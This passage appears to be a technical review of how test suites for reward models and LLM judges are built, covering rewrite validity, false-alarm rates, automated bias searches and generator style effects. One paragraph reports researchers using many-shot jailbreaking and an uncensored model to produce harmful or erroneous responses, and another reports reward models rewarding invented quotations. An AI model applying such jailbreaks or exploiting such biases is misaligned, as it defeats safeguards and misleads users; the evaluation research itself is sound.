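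Deleting the explanation of how each cause leads to warming, as the clarity rewrite does, was bound to lower completeness as well as clarity. Gemini had listed that explanation under both attributes, although the instruction asks for mutually exclusive ones. All four versions are still worse than the original, so they can test whether the score falls, but they are much weaker tests of which attribute made it fall.

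The checker rejects some rewrites. For example, it failed an attempt to make the rejected response more concise, perhaps because the edit had removed the table's header row. But a checker can miss the same errors as the generator, especially if the two are similar models, and a mistake in the checker's instruction affects every case. The printed instruction for checking improved answers, for instance, calls them "degraded". A language model can probably infer the intended meaning, but a tester shouldn't have to rely on that.

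Another of Crome's filters discards pairs that an existing reward model already ranks correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. This is useful for training because it concentrates on difficult examples. In a test suite, it would remove many of the cases that reward models pass and so understate the models' accuracy.

This takes a lot of computation. If each instruction is a separate call, a seed pair needs 26 calls: one to list the attributes, five to list their features, ten to write the new versions and ten to check them. The roughly 60,000 pairs in Crome's source data would need more than 1.5 million calls. A test suite with a thousand seeds would need 26,000, compared with 3,000 for reWordBench's paraphrases.

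### What the tester gives up

A tester who perturbs text with a language model rather than a rule has to check the output to find out what changed. Liu and colleagues told gpt-4o to remove Markdown without altering the content, but the average chosen response to their safety prompts shrank from 385 tokens to 172. Formatting marks are unlikely to make up more than half of a text, so gpt-4o probably cut or condensed sentences as well. A reward model that prefers the Markdown version may therefore be responding to the extra text. A script that deleted the marks would have left the words in place.

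The wording of the instruction also affects what the test measures. Reber and colleagues compare asking for a "more helpful" response with asking for one that is more helpful because it provides additional information or clarification. The second instruction is clearer, but it also encourages a longer answer. Instructions also don't reliably control the size of the change. Crome prompts the model for a "significantly" worse response, but how much worse can vary from one text to the next.

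Output can vary between runs and between generators. Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench when the Crome team wanted to use it, so the team rebuilt it from the published description, using gpt-4o for the paraphrases and back-translations and newer OpenAI speech models for the back-transcriptions. A rule that adds ten quotation marks gives the same text in both versions of the benchmark, but the paraphrases come from different generators, so a reward model's results on them aren't directly comparable. Publishing the generated texts solves this for existing cases, but adding new seeds still requires access to the same generator.

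It can also be hard to get some generators to write bad answers. To put factual errors into good responses, Liu and colleagues used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of the behaviour that the model would normally avoid. For harmful responses, they switched to an uncensored version of Llama, while gpt-4o wrote the refusals that a reward model should score higher. Because different models wrote the two kinds of response, a reward model could tell some chosen and rejected responses apart by style, without judging safety.

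### Checking the rewrites by hand

People can catch errors that automatic filters miss. Annotators for Liu and colleagues checked that each chosen chat response was correct and that the rejected one contained an error, which cut the chat prompts from 519 to 183. To build FBI, a suite of 2,400 cases for testing language models that grade answers, Doddapaneni and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to damage its own answers in 22 ways and had people examine every damaged version.

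A rule could handle some of the 22 categories, such as adding spelling mistakes or changing 1987 to 1887. Others require understanding the answer, because the generator has to remove a fact that the answer depends on, put events in the wrong order, or make a false assumption about what the user asked. In one reasoning category, it leaves the solution correct and changes only the final result.

The team read a quarter of the output in each category and refined the instructions until they were satisfied. GPT-4-Turbo still sometimes strayed from the requested change, made the wrong type of change, or correctly explained an error that it had failed to put into the text. A tester who read only the explanations would have missed the last kind of mistake.

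Reviewers compared each damaged answer with the original and marked it valid, invalid or, if the edit didn't deserve a lower score, "score invariant". This is a sensible use of failed degradations, which can become invariance tests. FBI's final suite has 1,884 cases in which the score should fall and 516 in which it should not. Some of the 516 are paraphrases by another generator, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked only a sample of those.

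In this suite, GPT-4-Turbo gave the damaged answer the same score as the original in 54% of the factual cases and 25% of the reasoning cases when it graded answers one at a time and explained its scores. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote both versions of those answers. It did better than the other graders when no grader had a reference answer, and we can't tell how much its familiarity with the text helped. Using a generator that isn't also under test would avoid this problem.

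Reber and colleagues note that having people read the rewrites is a good way to confirm that the target attribute changed, but a poor way to spot unintended changes in grammar or tone. For example, a reviewer looking for a wrong date will usually find it but may not notice that the generator also fixed the punctuation.

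## Which weaknesses a suite covers and how many of its tests are valid

Reading every case, as FBI did, reveals invalid tests but doesn't show which weaknesses the suite fails to cover. A suite with thousands of valid cases can still miss a serious weakness because nobody thought of a recipe for it.

Building a perturbation test involves thinking of a recipe and writing the changed text. A language model can do either job without the other, but comparisons of templates with language models often treat the two jobs as one.

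| Who thinks of the recipe | A fixed rule changes the text | A language model changes the text |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Add ten quotation marks to each end of a response | Paraphrase a response |
| A language model | Put three spaces between words | Add an insult without swear words to a neutral text |

The weaknesses a suite covers depend mainly on who comes up with the perturbations. Coverage is also limited by whether a script or a language model writes them, because no script can make a whole response sound warmer. But a language model that only carries out a person's list of perturbations covers no weaknesses beyond those on the list.

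### A fixed list against recipes made for each scorer

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) combines recipes written by people with test cases written by a model. Its open-source tool, JRH, tests language models that grade text (LLM judges) and uses the same short list of recipes for every judge.

| Recipe | Expected relation |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the response so that it clearly breaks the grading rules | The verdict changes |
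| Change blank lines, insert clusters of spaces, or indent lines | The score stays the same |
| Paraphrase the response | The score stays the same |
| Write a longer or shorter version with the same content | The score stays the same |
| Submit an identical copy | The score stays the same |
| Write responses aimed at each level of a grading scale | The score matches the intended level |

A list like this needs few calls to a language model, only 80 for eight tests on ten responses. But it can reveal only the weaknesses its recipes test for. On two of the three benchmarks with layout tests, the four judges that Dev and colleagues tried had their lowest average scores on those tests. Dev and colleagues infer that typos are more likely to disrupt judges than changes of meaning are, but JRH has no recipe for typos, so its results can't show that.

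A fixed list also assigns each recipe one expected relation, regardless of what the judge is meant to assess. Ludwick and Hsiao object that layout does not affect whether a summary is faithful to its source but may well affect whether it looks professional.

SANE therefore uses a language model to generate the recipes as well. Its input is a scorer (a judge together with the criterion it should apply), the scorer's code and some sample texts. It starts from six general requirements, such as monotonicity (more toxic text should not get a lower toxicity score) and robustness to changes that don't matter. A language-model agent then lists the abilities this particular scorer needs and writes recipes for each. The energy audit with the veiled insult came from a recipe for testing whether a toxicity scorer recognises insults that contain no swear words.

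Ludwick and Hsiao compared the two systems on scorers for five criteria: faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the cases for both systems from the same 1,200 examples of news, interviews and council meetings, and nobody edited the output. GPT-5.2 then judged whether the cases were valid, taking the majority of three answers to each question. Each suitable recipe and its ten cases form a "test family", which counts as validated if at least six of the cases are valid.

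| | SANE | JRH |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates (one recipe paired with one scorer) | 133 | 35 |
| Candidates in which the recipe suits the scorer | 108 | 25 |
| Unique recipes among the suitable candidates | 108 | 7 |
| Validated families | 77 | 21 |
| Validated families that found a fault | 31 | 10 |
| Rank correlation with human-labelled judge quality | 0.852 | 0.100 |

The count of 108 against 7 overstates the gap for any one scorer. JRH reuses its seven recipes, so a recipe that suits all five scorers counts once, whereas SANE writes new recipes for each scorer. A single scorer has on average about 21 suitable recipes from SANE and five from JRH, which is the more relevant comparison for someone testing one reward model. The 21 recipes may also cover fewer than 21 weaknesses, because several can test the same one, as the 864 sentences from one CheckList template do.

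Where JRH's recipes applied, they found faults at least as often as SANE's tests did. Ten of JRH's 21 validated families (48%) found a fault, compared with 31 of SANE's 77 (40%). For coherence, the counts were three of four for JRH and four of eleven for SANE. SANE's advantage was that it found faults in all five scorers, whereas JRH found none in the scorers for professionalism and toxicity. It is doubtful that the professionalism scorer has no faults, because its ratings had a correlation of only 0.336 with human ratings of politeness, which is one component of professionalism.

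The advantage also depends on how many valid cases a family needs. If all ten must be valid, SANE keeps 22 families, eight of which found a fault, and JRH keeps 14, seven of which found a fault. Ludwick and Hsiao argue, fairly, that a valid case doesn't become invalid because others from the same recipe are. But a family with six valid cases out of ten is useful only if the tester can tell which six are valid.

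For the rank correlation, Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 language models by their pass rates on the faithfulness tests, and again by how well the models distinguished faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a human-labelled collection. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. SANE's ranking was close to the FaithBench ranking, but models of very different quality had similarly high pass rates on JRH.

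This is the best evidence that SANE's extra recipes measure something real, but part of the difference may come from the suites' different sizes. The comparison used 165 valid cases from SANE and 55 from JRH. For a hypothetical judge that passes about 90% of cases, the standard error of the pass rate is about 4 points on 55 cases and about 2 points on 165. Small differences between judges would therefore be harder to see with JRH even if its recipes were equally good. Ludwick and Hsiao made this comparison only for faithfulness.

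These results compare two ways of getting recipes, not templates with rewrites, because a language model wrote the cases in both systems. The scorers were also LLM judges with a written criterion, not reward models trained to output a score. SANE's agent reads the criterion to decide which recipes fit. A reward model trained on preference pairs has no written criterion, only the vague aim of matching human preference, so an agent would have less to work from and more of its recipes would be open to dispute.

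### The chance that a case is valid

Ludwick and Hsiao's three conditions for a valid case give a simple formula. Let $A$ mean that the recipe suits the scorer, $Z$ that the text carries out the recipe, $I$ that the expected relation applies to that text, and $J$ that all three hold. Then:

$$\Pr(J) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(Z \mid A)\,\Pr(I \mid A, Z)$$

The share of valid tests is the product of three shares. The first is the share of recipes that suit the scorer. The second is the share of texts written from those recipes that actually carry them out. The third is the share of the remaining cases in which the expected relation applies.

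| | SANE | JRH |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe suits the scorer | 0.812 | 0.714 |
| Text carries it out | 0.708 | 0.860 |
| Relation applies | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Case is valid | 0.568 | 0.606 |

JRH and SANE produce invalid cases for different reasons. JRH's fixed recipes were not written for the scorer being tested, so they suit it less often, but a language model can usually carry them out. Adding a blank line, for example, is easier than writing an insult that is belittling, relevant and free of swear words. SANE's recipes suit the scorer more often, but about 29% of the texts written for suitable recipes fail to do what the recipe asked. Roughly four in ten candidate cases are invalid in each system, so both systems' output needs filtering before use.

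The near-perfect figures for the expected relation may be too high. GPT-5.2 made all these judgements, and three answers from one model can repeat the same mistake. Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that human annotation would give an independent estimate of GPT-5.2's errors. Lenient relations, such as the one for the energy audit, also apply to almost any text.

A fixed rule can fail the third condition even when it follows the recipe perfectly. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair according to whether the difference should affect the answer. For example, swapping "man" for "woman" shouldn't change advice about a CV, but it should change advice about cancer screening. A script can make the swap correctly in both prompts, but a test that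 expects the advice to stay the same is valid only for the CV.

The swap also complicates the scoring rule, because scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable. Demir and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model gave the same response higher scores when the prompt described someone white or male. This gap alone doesn't prove that the model would choose worse answers for anyone. To compare answers to the two prompts, Demir and colleagues use a rule to replace the demographic words in one answer, then score both answers under the same prompt.

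Human reviewers can estimate validity without relying on another model, and the results depend heavily on the kind of change. Dev and colleagues reviewed JRH's cases for three text benchmarks and found none that needed editing, though they had only ten source items per benchmark. For a fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, the cases were records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. Reviewers changed 14 of the 16 records that the generator was asked to edit so that the agent broke a rule, but only two of the 16 it was asked to edit so that the agent followed the grading rules. Dev and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the safety training of the generator, GPT-4o.

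### How invalid cases distort a failure rate

Suppose that a share $v$ of a suite's cases are valid. The reward model breaks the expected relation in a share $f$ of the valid cases and a share $g$ of the invalid ones. The tester, who can't tell the two kinds apart, sees a mixture:

$$\text{observed} = v f + (1 - v)\, g$$

Suppose 80% of the cases in a suite are valid, and a good reward model fails 5% of them. It also breaks the relation in half of the invalid cases, perhaps because a "paraphrase" made the answer worse.

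$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14$$

A true failure rate of 5% is measured as 14%. Ten of those 14 percentage points come from broken tests, so about 70% of the reported failures are false alarms. Most of the failures a suite reports can therefore be wrong even when most of its tests are valid. Adding more cases doesn't correct this, because it only makes the 14% estimate more precise.

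Invalid cases can also lower the observed rate. If a generator returns the text unchanged, the reward model automatically passes an invariance test, so $g$ is zero and the 5% rate is measured as 4%. In a degradation test, which requires the score to fall, unchanged text gets the same score and the model always fails. Unchanged text therefore makes a reward model look more stable in invariance tests and less sensitive in degradation tests than it really is.

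Comparisons between two reward models are not safe either, since $g$ can differ between them. If a paraphrase accidentally introduces a factual error, the better reward model is the one more likely to notice and mark the answer down. Here is an invented example with 80% valid cases:

| Reward model | Failures on valid cases | Failures on invalid cases | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 16.0% |
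| B | 8% | 40% | 14.4% |

Model A is more reliable on every test that means anything, but it comes out looking worse.

A tester can correct for this by reading two random samples. The first sample, drawn from all the cases, gives an estimate of $v$. The other, drawn only from the failures, gives the share that are genuine, $t$. Since the genuine failures make up $vf$ of all cases,

$$f = \frac{t \times \text{observed}}{v}$$

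In the 14% example, $t$ is 0.04/0.14, or about 29%, and the formula gives 5%. Estimating $t$ and $v$ requires reading both the failures and a general sample, because the failures alone would leave $v$ unknown and a general sample alone would include too few failures to estimate $t$ well.

Counting families instead of cases makes the problem worse if one failure is enough to count a family. SANE counts a family as finding a fault when a single valid case breaks its relation. Suppose 3% of the cases the checker approves are invalid and break the relation. A family of ten approved cases would then contain at least one false fault 26% of the time ($1 - 0.97^{10}$). The true error rate of the GPT-5.2 panel is unknown, so it is unclear how many of the 31 and 10 fault-finding families are affected.

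### False alarms in metamorphic tests of language models

Cho and colleagues measured this kind of distortion. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and ran 36 of them, using short programs for simple changes such as swapped letters and a language model, Hermes 2, for harder ones such as paraphrases. About 18% of the tests broke their relation, but only around 60% of the violations they read by hand were genuine, which puts the genuine failure rate at about 11%. This estimate is rough because they read the same number of violations from each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how many each had.

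The most common cause of a false alarm was a faulty change to the input. Some changes were too large for a relation under which the answer should stay the same. One misspelling rule turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which even a careful reader might not understand. Other changes were too small for a relation under which the answer should differ. The right relation could also vary with the task. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" doesn't change the meaning of a question about buildings, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review might properly raise its sentiment score.

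Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. For example, an automatic similarity measure often counted two answers as different when both meant "unknown" in different words. A reward model returns a number, which largely removes this source of error, so most of the remaining false alarms in a reward-model suite would probably come from the perturbations themselves.

Running a failed test again doesn't reveal whether it was valid. Cho and colleagues repeated the tests that had failed, for ten runs in all. Of the false alarms caused by a faulty change to the input, 46% recurred in every run, compared with 21% of the genuine faults. This makes sense, because a question that has lost its meaning is still meaningless each time a model answers it. If a reward model returns the same score each time, every failure recurs, so recurrence can't distinguish valid tests from invalid ones.

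Error rates like these also occur in tests of other language software. Cho and colleagues list 15 earlier studies, whose highest reported false-alarm rates range from 0% to 57%, with the worst in machine translation. This wide range suggests that a tester has to measure the validity rate for each kind of change rather than rely on a rate from another suite.

Valid tests can also miss errors. In about 27% of Cho and colleagues' tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held, often because the answer to the changed input was wrong in a similar way. A reward model that always scores a popular misconception above the truth would pass any number of paraphrase tests on that subject, so finding the error requires a label or a directional test.

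### Searching for biases that nobody listed

SANE starts from general requirements and reasons toward recipes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, start from the scores of an actual reward model. They define a bias as an attribute that the reward model likes and a trusted judge dislikes. To measure the reward model's liking for an attribute $A$, a language model makes minimal edits to a response so that one version has the attribute and the other doesn't:

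$$R(A) = \text{average of } \big[\,r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})\,\big]$$

The attribute is a bias if $R(A)$ is above zero and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the version with the attribute less than half the time.

The search begins with 20 handwritten topics, such as workplace emails and conspiracy theories. Language models write prompts on each topic, six other models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then sees several answers to a prompt with their scores and suggests attributes that might explain the differences. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores it sees, so that the answers the reward model scored highest appear to be the worst. This encourages the language model to look for flaws in those answers. Wang and colleagues also don't mention reward-model bias to it, because it might then repeat well-known examples from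 its training data.

The program tests the suggested attributes, keeps the most promising, obtains variations on them and repeats the process. Wang and colleagues ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. Seventeen candidates from seven of the 20 topics passed automatic filters and a manual check. Ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts.

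The strangest weakness was a preference for triple spaces between words. The search found it in four steps, starting from a typo in a sampled answer to a political question.

| Step | Candidate attribute | Mean score change | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
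| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two candidates lowered the score, so they weren't biases. A tester who went through a list of ideas once would have dropped them and never tried triple spaces. On the final test prompts, triple spaces raised the average score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which language model made the edit.

A person could also have found this bias with a fixed list, since JRH's layout tests include clusters of extra spaces. But coverage depends on the topics of the seeds as well as on the recipes. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, the mean score change ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, and the 20 figures averaged about 0.07. A tester who applied the recipe to a mixed set of prompts and looked only at the average change would have seen almost no effect.

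The other main finding concerns invented facts. On questions about events that never happened, the language model's search found that the reward model gave higher scores on average to answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. In one case, the original answer said that it couldn't verify whether a patch had changed a video game, and the edited version added a made-up statement from the game's developer. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias than the one the search had found, so they wrote a more general attribute themselves: specific, false details that are not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, and the judge preferred the result only 16% of the time.

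Not all ten biases are so clear-cut. One is advising people who ask about conspiracy theories to see a mental health professional if the topic is causing them distress. The judge usually preferred answers without this advice, which is understandable if the question was about aircraft trails, but some readers would find the suggestion kind. Even when a language model thinks of the recipe, someone still has to decide what a good reward model should prefer.

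Wang and colleagues also tested whether repeating the search is worth the trouble. They compared five rounds with four variations per candidate, three rounds with eight, and a single round, with 320 attributes in total each time. To score the results, they sorted the surviving biases from strongest to weakest and reduced each one's contribution if it resembled a stronger one:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i R(A_i)\Big(1 - \max_{j<i}\,\text{similarity}(A_i, A_j)\Big)$$

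Without this penalty, ten wordings of the same bias would count as ten discoveries. Five rounds did best and one round worst. But Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any surviving biases, so they call for more runs before drawing firm conclusions.

Biases that the search missed are harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of a reward model's biases. Wang and colleagues therefore planted some. They chose three features that a simple program can detect (an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists). Whenever the planted feature was present, they added a bonus to the reward model's score and subtracted the same amount from the score of the model standing in for the judge. They also added random noise to both scores, then checked whether the language model suggested the planted feature.

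The language model often suggested the feature that earned the bonus, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. But as Wang and colleagues partly recognise, if the scores carried little information, the language model was probably suggesting features it noticed in the answers or already associated with bias, rather than inferring them from the scores. The feature's frequency mattered much more than the noise. The language model did best when answers with and without the feature were both common in the sample, and it struggled when the feature was very rare or nearly universal. The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had only ten trials.

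The planted biases tested only the first round of suggestions, and all three are well-known quirks of chatbot writing, so the results give little evidence about whether the search would find something as odd as triple spaces. A search that depends on sampled answers is also weakest on rare responses, which an optimiser may discover and then produce constantly. Later rounds can go beyond the samples, as the spacing example shows, but only through small changes to something already there.

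Once the search has produced a recipe, there is again a choice between a script and a language model to write the edits. Wang and colleagues used language models for every edit and then had another language model check whether the attribute was present. Triple spaces appeared in 99.2% of the edited texts, whereas a script would have achieved 100%. The figure was 77.3% for long, multi-sentence bullet points in lists of video ideas, which no simple script could have written.

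He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, try to make the suggestions more accurate by training a small language model to name the behaviours that made one response score higher than another. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion succeeds only if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it, and these results become training data for the next version of the explainer. On one reward model, the best explainer succeeded 48.44% of the time, compared with 35.57% for GPT-4o. More than half of its suggestions still failed, so a tester should check them before using them as recipes.

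He and colleagues identified six possible biases from 50 response pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, polished wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Their example of the last one shows how easily a good method for writing tests can produce a doubtful one. The original response tells the user to expect about 70% accuracy from a model. The edited version adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in that estimate, a figure that appears nowhere in the user's question. The score could therefore change because of the cautious phrasing or because of the invented number.

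## How the generator's writing style enters the reward score

The invented confidence figure in that last example is one instance of a wider problem. A rewrite almost always changes more than the tester asked for, and the reward model scores the whole text. If $y$ is the original response and $y'$ is the rewrite, the score change is a sum:

$$r(x, y') - r(x, y) = T + G$$

$T$ is the effect of the target attribute, and $G$ is the effect of everything else that the generator changed, including any interaction between the two. The tester wants to know $T$ but can observe only the sum. Reading the sum as $T$ can produce a bias that doesn't exist or hide one that does, as in these invented cases:

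| Instruction to the generator | $T$ | $G$ | Measured change | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the tone warmer | 0.0 | +0.6 (it also fixed the typos) | +0.6 | The reward model favours warmth |
| Make the answer longer | +0.5 | −0.5 (it added stock phrases that score badly) | 0.0 | The reward model ignores length |
| Insert a factual error | −0.8 | +0.6 (it smoothed the prose) | −0.2 | The reward model barely notices errors |

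Some off-target changes are accidents that raise the score in one case and lower it in another. A large suite averages these out. If accidents shift individual scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 1,000 cases has a standard error of only about 0.03. Generator style doesn't average out, because the generator makes the same sort of change every time. If its polish adds 0.4 points to each rewrite, the result is 0.4 points too high with 1,000 cases and still 0.4 points too high with a million. (RATE, the method from Reber and colleagues, tries to remove this constant error.)

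How much this matters depends on whether reward models really do respond to the way language models write.

### Model-written text against human text

Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) found in *ReMoDetect* that an ordinary reward model could already detect machine-written text fairly well. They took a small open model from OpenAssistant, with 435 million parameters, and compared its scores for stories by GPT-4 and human stories from a Reddit writing forum. A randomly chosen GPT-4 story outscored a randomly chosen human one 92.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Their explanation is that developers train chat models so heavily to write what people prefer that the output scores higher than human writing.

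The advantage was smaller for other kinds of text. Across stories, news articles and answers to biomedical questions combined, the figure was 79.0%, which implies an average of about 72% for the news articles and biomedical answers. Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model further as a detector and reached 97.9%, but that result is not evidence about reward models without this training. They saw the same tendency in three other reward models not trained for detection, two built on Gemma and one on Llama 3, when GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote the stories.

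This evidence compares different authors, whose stories can differ in more ways than a story and its rewrite. One prompt is about a teenager who can see how dangerous people are. The human writer uses clipped fragments and includes a friend who murdered his family. GPT-4 Turbo's narrator follows a shady man through a market, sees him help an elderly woman with her groceries, and learns that everyone has light and dark sides. A reward model could score the second story higher for its clean grammar, its gentler subject or its tidy moral. A paraphrase of the first story might clean up the grammar but shouldn't make the subject gentler or add a tidy moral.

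The OpenAssistant model is also a poor judge by current standards. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 26.4% on RewardBench 2, where guessing would get about 25%. The model also strongly tended to give longer responses higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.61), so length could have widened the gap if the GPT-4 texts were longer than the human ones, or narrowed it if they were shorter.

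### Reward models and their own families

Some language models write better answers than others, so a high score for one model's text doesn't show that the reward model prefers its style. To account for this, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with one another in *RewardBench 2*. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had many reward models rank the eight answers to each prompt. Each reward model started from Llama, Qwen, or Tulu, a family that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama. If Tulu's answers are good, every reward model should rank them highly, but Tulu-based reward models that favor Tulu's style should rank them higher than the others do.

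They did, and the same held for Llama and Qwen. Malik and colleagues call the preference slight but statistically significant. It remained when they separated the reward models by training data, but the data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes responses written by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on a different collection did.

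One possible explanation is that a reward model keeps some of the biases of the language model it started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten open reward models and found that those built on Llama favoured words related to agency (roughly, competence and self-assertion), while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion (warmth and connection to others). The difference persisted when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and the researchers traced it to the word probabilities of the underlying language models.

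Shared pretraining can't fully explain the family effect. The Tulu and Llama reward models were built from the same pretrained model, yet the Tulu ones still ranked Tulu's text higher, so later training must contribute. The effect may not be entirely about style either. A reward model and a language model built from the same base model may share factual errors, and the reward model would then fail to penalize those errors in the language model's text.

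Some evidence suggests that mixing responses from different models does little harm in an ordinary benchmark. For their factuality questions, Malik and colleagues compared sets in which one model wrote all four responses with sets that drew on several models. Neither kind was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the various versions correlated above 0.85. But style is a bigger risk in a suite of rewrites, because a single generator usually writes every changed text and its quirks all shift the scores in the same direction.

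### Styles that raise the score and styles that lower it

So far, the evidence has been about bonuses. Fein and colleagues looked for penalties as well, using a measure of how typical a text is of a particular language model. For a language model $m$, they computed $s_m(y \mid x)$, the log probability that $m$ gives to the response, divided by the response's size in bytes. A plain, predictable sentence gets a high value from every model, so they subtracted the median value from the other models in a panel of ten:

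$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

A high $\Delta s_m$ means that the response is more probable under $m$ than under most of the others. Fein and colleagues computed it for 4,800 responses by 24 language models to real users' prompts, then measured the rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the score from each of five reward models. These are the results for five of the ten styles:

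| Style of | Allen AI Llama-8B | Skywork Llama-8B | Skywork Qwen-8B | Skywork Qwen-0.6B | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.01 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |

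If these correlations reflect cause and effect, the sign of $G$ depends on both the generator and the reward model. For example, a rewrite in the style of Llama-2-7B-chat would lose points with all three Skywork models but gain points with OpenAssistant's.

The correlations are mostly weak. Their average size is about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in the reward ranks, and the largest is 0.37, which corresponds to about 14%. Fein and colleagues also did not hold response quality fixed. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perhaps because the responses to which it assigns high probability tend to be good ones. Quality is a less convincing explanation for Llama-2-7B-chat, because the results differ between reward models on the same 4,800 responses. OpenAssistant's tendency to score longer responses higher could be part of the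 reason for that difference.

The family effect is hard to find in these numbers. Two of the Skywork models share a training pipeline but have different base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For the Llama-3.1 style, the Llama-based model has a correlation of 0.19 and the Qwen-based one 0.17, a difference within the margin of error. For the Qwen3-8B style, the Llama-based model has the higher correlation, 0.08 against 0.06. The two studies measure different things, since Malik and colleagues compared texts by author and Fein and colleagues by probability. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that a reward model favors its own family's style most.

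In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues used actual rewrites. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school mathematics problems and kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each. They then told the same model to make the correct answer much more verbose, with more explanation and context, which raised its average length from 171 words to 477. The middle columns below show how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. In a separate test on the same kind of problem, a smaller Llama model wrote 64 answers to each question. The last column shows how closely the score followed length among those answers.

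| Reward model | Original correct answer | Verbose rewrite | Correlation of score with length in ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.297 |
| Skywork Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.024 |
| Skywork Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.005 |
| Skywork Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.022 |
| Allen AI Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.030 |

Fein and colleagues interpret the drops in the lower four rows as reverse length bias, caused by developers overcorrecting for the older kind. They may be right, but for those four reward models, length was almost unrelated to score among ordinary answers, while the verbose rewrites lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points. The penalty may begin only at extreme lengths, or the rewrites may have contained something else that deserved a lower score, such as irrelevant context or a mistake in one of the new explanations. In the equation, the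 drop is $T + G$, and the experiment can't separate the two terms.

Telling a model to write badly may change its writing in unintended ways. In the factuality questions that Malik and colleagues built, some wrong answers contained ordinary mistakes and others came from models told to make subtle factual errors. Reward models caught the ordinary mistakes less often. The deliberate errors may just have been more obvious, or the instruction may have changed the writing in other ways that reward models detect. Either way, a test suite made of deliberate degradations probably overstates how well a reward model detects flaws.

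The evidence that reward models penalise a generator's style is therefore weak, consisting of modest correlations and rewrites that changed several things at once. The evidence that they favour a generator's style is stronger but has a similar limitation, because none of these studies changes a text's style while holding its content and quality fixed.

### Why rewriting both responses may not cancel the effect

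Giving both responses the same treatment looks like a way out. When a rule puts quotation marks around both, each loses some points for ugliness and the ranking usually survives. With a rewrite, the chosen response's lead over the rejected one changes by

$$\Delta\text{lead} = (T_c + G_c) - (T_r + G_r)$$

where $c$ and $r$ stand for the chosen and rejected responses. A good paraphrase has no target effect, so both $T$ terms are zero and the change is $G_c - G_r$. This is zero only if the generator's other changes are worth the same number of points in both responses, and they may not be if one response was already in the generator's style.

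Suppose that a language model wrote the chosen response, a person wrote the rejected one, and the reward model gives a bonus of 1.0 (an invented figure) to text in the usual style of language models. Rewriting adds that bonus to the rejected response, but the chosen response already has it.

| | Chosen (model-written) | Rejected (human-written) | Lead | Bradley-Terry probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
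| Original | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.62 |
| Both rewritten | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The ranking flips, and the tester mislabels a real fault as a failure of robustness to paraphrase. The reward model isn't sensitive to paraphrase as such, since it would give the same score to other rewordings in the same style. Its weakness is the bonus, which was the only reason it ranked the original pair correctly. Without the bonus, the chosen response would have scored 1.0 and the rejected one 1.5.

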